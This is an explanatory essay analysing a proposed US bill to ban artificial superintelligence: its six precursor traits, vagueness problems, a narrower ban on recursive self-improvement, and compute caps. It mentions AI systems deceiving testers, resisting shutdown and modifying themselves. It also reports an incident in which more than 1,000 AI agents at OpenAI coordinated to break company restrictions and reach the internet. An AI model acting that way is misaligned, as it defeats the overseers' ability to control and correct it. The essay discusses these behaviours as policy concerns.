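Nobody can test a system for superintelligence until someone has built it, and a realistic test of whether it could disempower humanity might cause that outcome. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence could therefore fail the first time anyone broke it. To prevent superintelligence from being built, a law has to rely on something that appears earlier in development.

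Nuclear regulators have the same problem and solve it by controlling the materials for a bomb as well as the bomb. International inspectors class uranium as highly enriched once uranium-235 makes up 20 percent of it, a share they can measure in a sample. AI has no equally clear measurement, so the bill describes abilities in words.

Schlangen and Roll Call together identify the first five traits in the table. The sixth is probably resistance to shutdown, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders named as a banned ability in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

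| Trait | Why it is worrying | Useful software that a broad reading might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Progress could outrun regulators | A program that searches for better training settings |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | The system could steal money, data or computing power | A tool that tests a company's own defences |
| Giving "uplift" (added ability) in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Attackers could use it | A model that predicts which drugs are toxic |
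| Deceiving humans | Testers could not trust their results | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | A model could change after the department approved it | An assistant that edits its own saved instructions |
| Resisting shutdown (probably) | People could not stop the system | Server software that restarts itself after a crash |

The case for a ban is strongest for the first trait, because a law that waited for clearer signs of danger might easily come too late. Suppose superintelligence is four years of normal progress away. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays constant, legislators have two years to respond. But if better AI keeps speeding up research, so that the first year's worth of progress takes six months and each later year's worth takes half as long as the one before, they have just over 11 months.

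Any system that exceeded people at most kinds of thinking would presumably also exceed them at AI research, and so would have the first trait. A prosecutor would therefore rarely need to prove that it was superintelligent. If drafters defined the research trait well, they could drop the disputed comparison with human intelligence and the law would still cover nearly all the same systems.

Weapons uplift does not really belong on the Act's list of precursor traits. A model that helps a novice make a toxin is dangerous, but this ability doesn't bring it much closer to superintelligence. Developers' safety frameworks treat such help as a separate threat with its own safeguards, and a law could do the same.

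### Applying the first trait to current models

One of the bill's six precursor traits, as quoted by Reason, is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By their account, current models have at least two of the six traits.

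AI companies have provided similar evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, and METR attributed most of that increase to AI. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

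He is right about the grammar, but "automate" has two possible meanings. If a model must automate the *whole* process, a developer could defend itself by showing that people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Anthropic's view that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably has not met the company's threshold for automated research would support that defence. If automating *part* of the process is enough, the trait could cover programs that tune the settings of neural networks, which have existed for more than a decade. A court would probably look for a meaning in between, and the sponsors' remarks would push it towards one that includes today's best models.

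In that case, the leading companies would break the law just by keeping their models. The sponsors' summary suggests that they could comply by removing dangerous capabilities under the new agency's supervision. But skill at AI research consists mostly of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, so training it away would probably damage the abilities that ordinary customers pay for. A developer could instead add a filter that blocks requests for help with AI research. The public product might then be legal, but an employee with access to the weights could still use the model without the filter.

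On the broad reading, the approval tier would cover very few models. The bill would allow advanced AI onto the market once the rules are ready, but not a model as good as today's leaders. The department would mostly review models that were advanced in other ways, such as specialised systems for biology or weather forecasting.

### The sponsors' replies

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. Any preventive law does this, including the ban on private nuclear weapons. The more serious part of the complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, which the sponsors appear to accept. Casar has called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control". The sponsors point to an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.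 By the sponsors' account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

Another argument for the bill is that it holds companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. This is a good reply to companies that present any legal limit on development as unreasonable. But the companies promised to stop only if their safeguards were inadequate, whereas the bill bans the listed traits even where safeguards work.

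Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that risk. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke for himself, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. Neither argument depends on the list of traits being precise.

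Katja Grace (2026) offers a more general defence of broad bans in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace was not writing about this bill, but argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Whether this is right depends on the size of the risk. If another year of unchecked development carries a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which far outweighs the harm of banning a few harmless programs. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and delaying new medicines by a year could easily cause more. People who accept the higher figure have good reason to tolerate an overbroad ban, although they should still want one that courts will uphold.

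Others object that an American ban would help China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slower AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. To address this concern, the bill would use export controls and direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

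*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This greatly reduces the disadvantage of a temporary pause. It supports a permanent ban less well, because Chinese developers would still make progress by themselves and would eventually overtake a country that had stopped. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) addresses this problem by recommending that the US pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume slowly if China's leaders insist on racing. Under the sponsors' permanent ban, developers could resume only after an act of Congress.

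Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have withheld support for the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Vagueness and the drug analogue law

American criminal law already bans an open-ended class of substances. By the 1980s, chemists were avoiding drug laws by slightly changing the molecules of banned drugs. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Act. It covers a substance meant for human consumption if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the government's two strictest lists. Most courts also require a similar or stronger effect on the body, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended such an effect.

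"Substantially similar" is about as vague as "greatly accelerate". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one drug after chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. But courts have generally upheld the law. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned a seller of "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew either that the substance was legally controlled or what features made it an analogue. The Court noted that this requirement reduces vagueness.

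The superintelligence bill is weaker on each point that helped the drug law survive. A chemist can compare a new substance with a particular banned drug, but the bill's first trait has no such fixed reference. Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did. After three generations, research is about 2.2 times as fast as it was before the first (1.3³). A jury might well call that a great acceleration, but a developer could argue that the latest model added only 30 percent.

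A drug maker can also test a small sample before selling anything, but an AI developer has to train the model before testing it. Under the bill, the training itself is a crime if the model turns out to have the trait. The bill punishes recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the developer knew about the trait.

A reasonable argument for a recklessness standard is that, if the law required knowledge, a company could protect itself by never testing its models. But American courts already treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a person believes a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Congress could therefore require knowledge and still punish a company that cancelled a test because it feared the result. Requiring knowledge would make the criminal penalties considerably safer from a constitutional challenge.

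The words that introduce the list are probably the most vulnerable. As Schlangen describes it, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and then lists six. If a court treated the six as examples, the ban might extend to the ability to read or to write software, since either could lead to superintelligence in some sense. A judge would then have to predict the future of AI research, a task even more speculative than the one in the *Johnson* case. Deciding whether an existing model greatly accelerates research is also difficult, but courts more readily accept that kind of judgement because it concerns real evidence.

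A possible fix comes from the drug laws. The department could publish a list of models that have a trait, as the government does for banned drugs, and the criminal penalties could apply only to models on the list and to those that perform at least as well on named tests. Developers would then have a fixed standard to compare their models with. The department could also give developers binding advice before they train a new model that might pass those tests. That advice would not be available until the department opened, so the prison sentences would have to take effect no earlier than that.

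### Casar's "skinny bill"

Casar has since proposed a narrower bill. The day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, he posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

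The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes at least two very different meanings of the term. In the "easy" version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the "hard" version, a system redesigns itself, keeping its memories and goals but running on a more efficient structure. A ban on only the hard version would probably not affect current practice, because developers now use AI mainly to help train separate new models. A ban on the easy version would address the acceleration that worries Casar, but the law would have to specify how much work people must still do. If it required only human involvement, a company could comply by replacing 990 of its 1,000 researchers and keeping ten to approve the AI's proposals.

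*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects other definitions of related ideas from economists and forecasters. The economist William Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as economic growth above 20 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. Statisticians could measure this growth, but only long after the research that caused it. Holden Karnofsky describes AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His definition can cover a collection of systems as well as a single one, which would be useful in a statute because a company could otherwise avoid the definition by dividing its automated research among several models. But AI would meet his definition too late for Casar's purpose, because AI research could speed up dramatically well before AI could do essentially all the work in every science.

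The skinny bill has no text yet. It would avoid disputes about poker programs and toxicity models and focus on the trait with the strongest case for a ban. But it would not be much clearer than Casar's first bill unless he also wrote the definition that the first one lacks. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, is trying to identify workable risk thresholds for recursively self-improving systems and finds no consensus on how to oversee them.

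### Regulating the research instead of the system

A legislature could regulate what companies do, rather than what a system might become. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the work that makes AI more capable, so that a law or a voluntary agreement could limit the computing power companies use for it.

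Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, the restriction must still work if companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given project. Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they want a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety research and outsiders keep access to AI models. If the exemptions cause too many disputes, they would consider dropping the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

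In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave capabilities research uncounted. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This exempts most university research, which the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty could cover. A small experiment might still discover a much more efficient training method, although a company subject to the limit would have less computing power to exploit it.

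*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how such a limit could work. A company would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The paper's example company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the proposed cap of 15 percent, it would have to cut the research share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

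A cap set as a percentage becomes looser as a company grows. If the example company's total computing power triples every year, 15 percent of its total after one year equals 45 percent of its original total. After about 16 months, the company could do as much capabilities research as it did before the cap. Larsen and Dean do not expect the measure to be enough by itself, and want governments to use the extra year to adopt a more lasting policy.

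Capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but vagueness does much less damage in a cap on the share of computing power a company uses for that research than in a criminal ban. If an auditor and a company disagree about jobs that use 1 percent of its computing power, the company's research share might be either 14 or 15 percent, and it can move some work to stay safely below the cap. Under a ban, a dispute about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research could decide whether the company may exist. With a cap, a company can also classify a job before running it, so it knows in advance what the law allows.

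Another activity rule would limit which models companies may use for AI research, which would come closer to a ban on recursive self-improvement. elifland and romeo (2026) examine such rules in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a "lag", companies could use only models of at least a certain age, or models no more capable than the ones they had that long ago. With a 12-month lag, Anthropic's researchers in December 2026 would be using Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50 percent time horizon was about five hours, compared with about a working week for recent models. Under a "freeze", companies could not use any model above a fixed level of capability for research, which would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

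Westover and Sheffield consider a cap on computing power about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A lag based on a model's age would be the easiest to write into a skinny bill because a court can check a date, but it would still need a definition of AI research. If an engineer used the newest model to repair a billing program and then to fix a fault in the training software, only the second job would clearly be AI research. If the engineer also asked the model to speed up a database that both programs use, Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives would favour counting that as research too.
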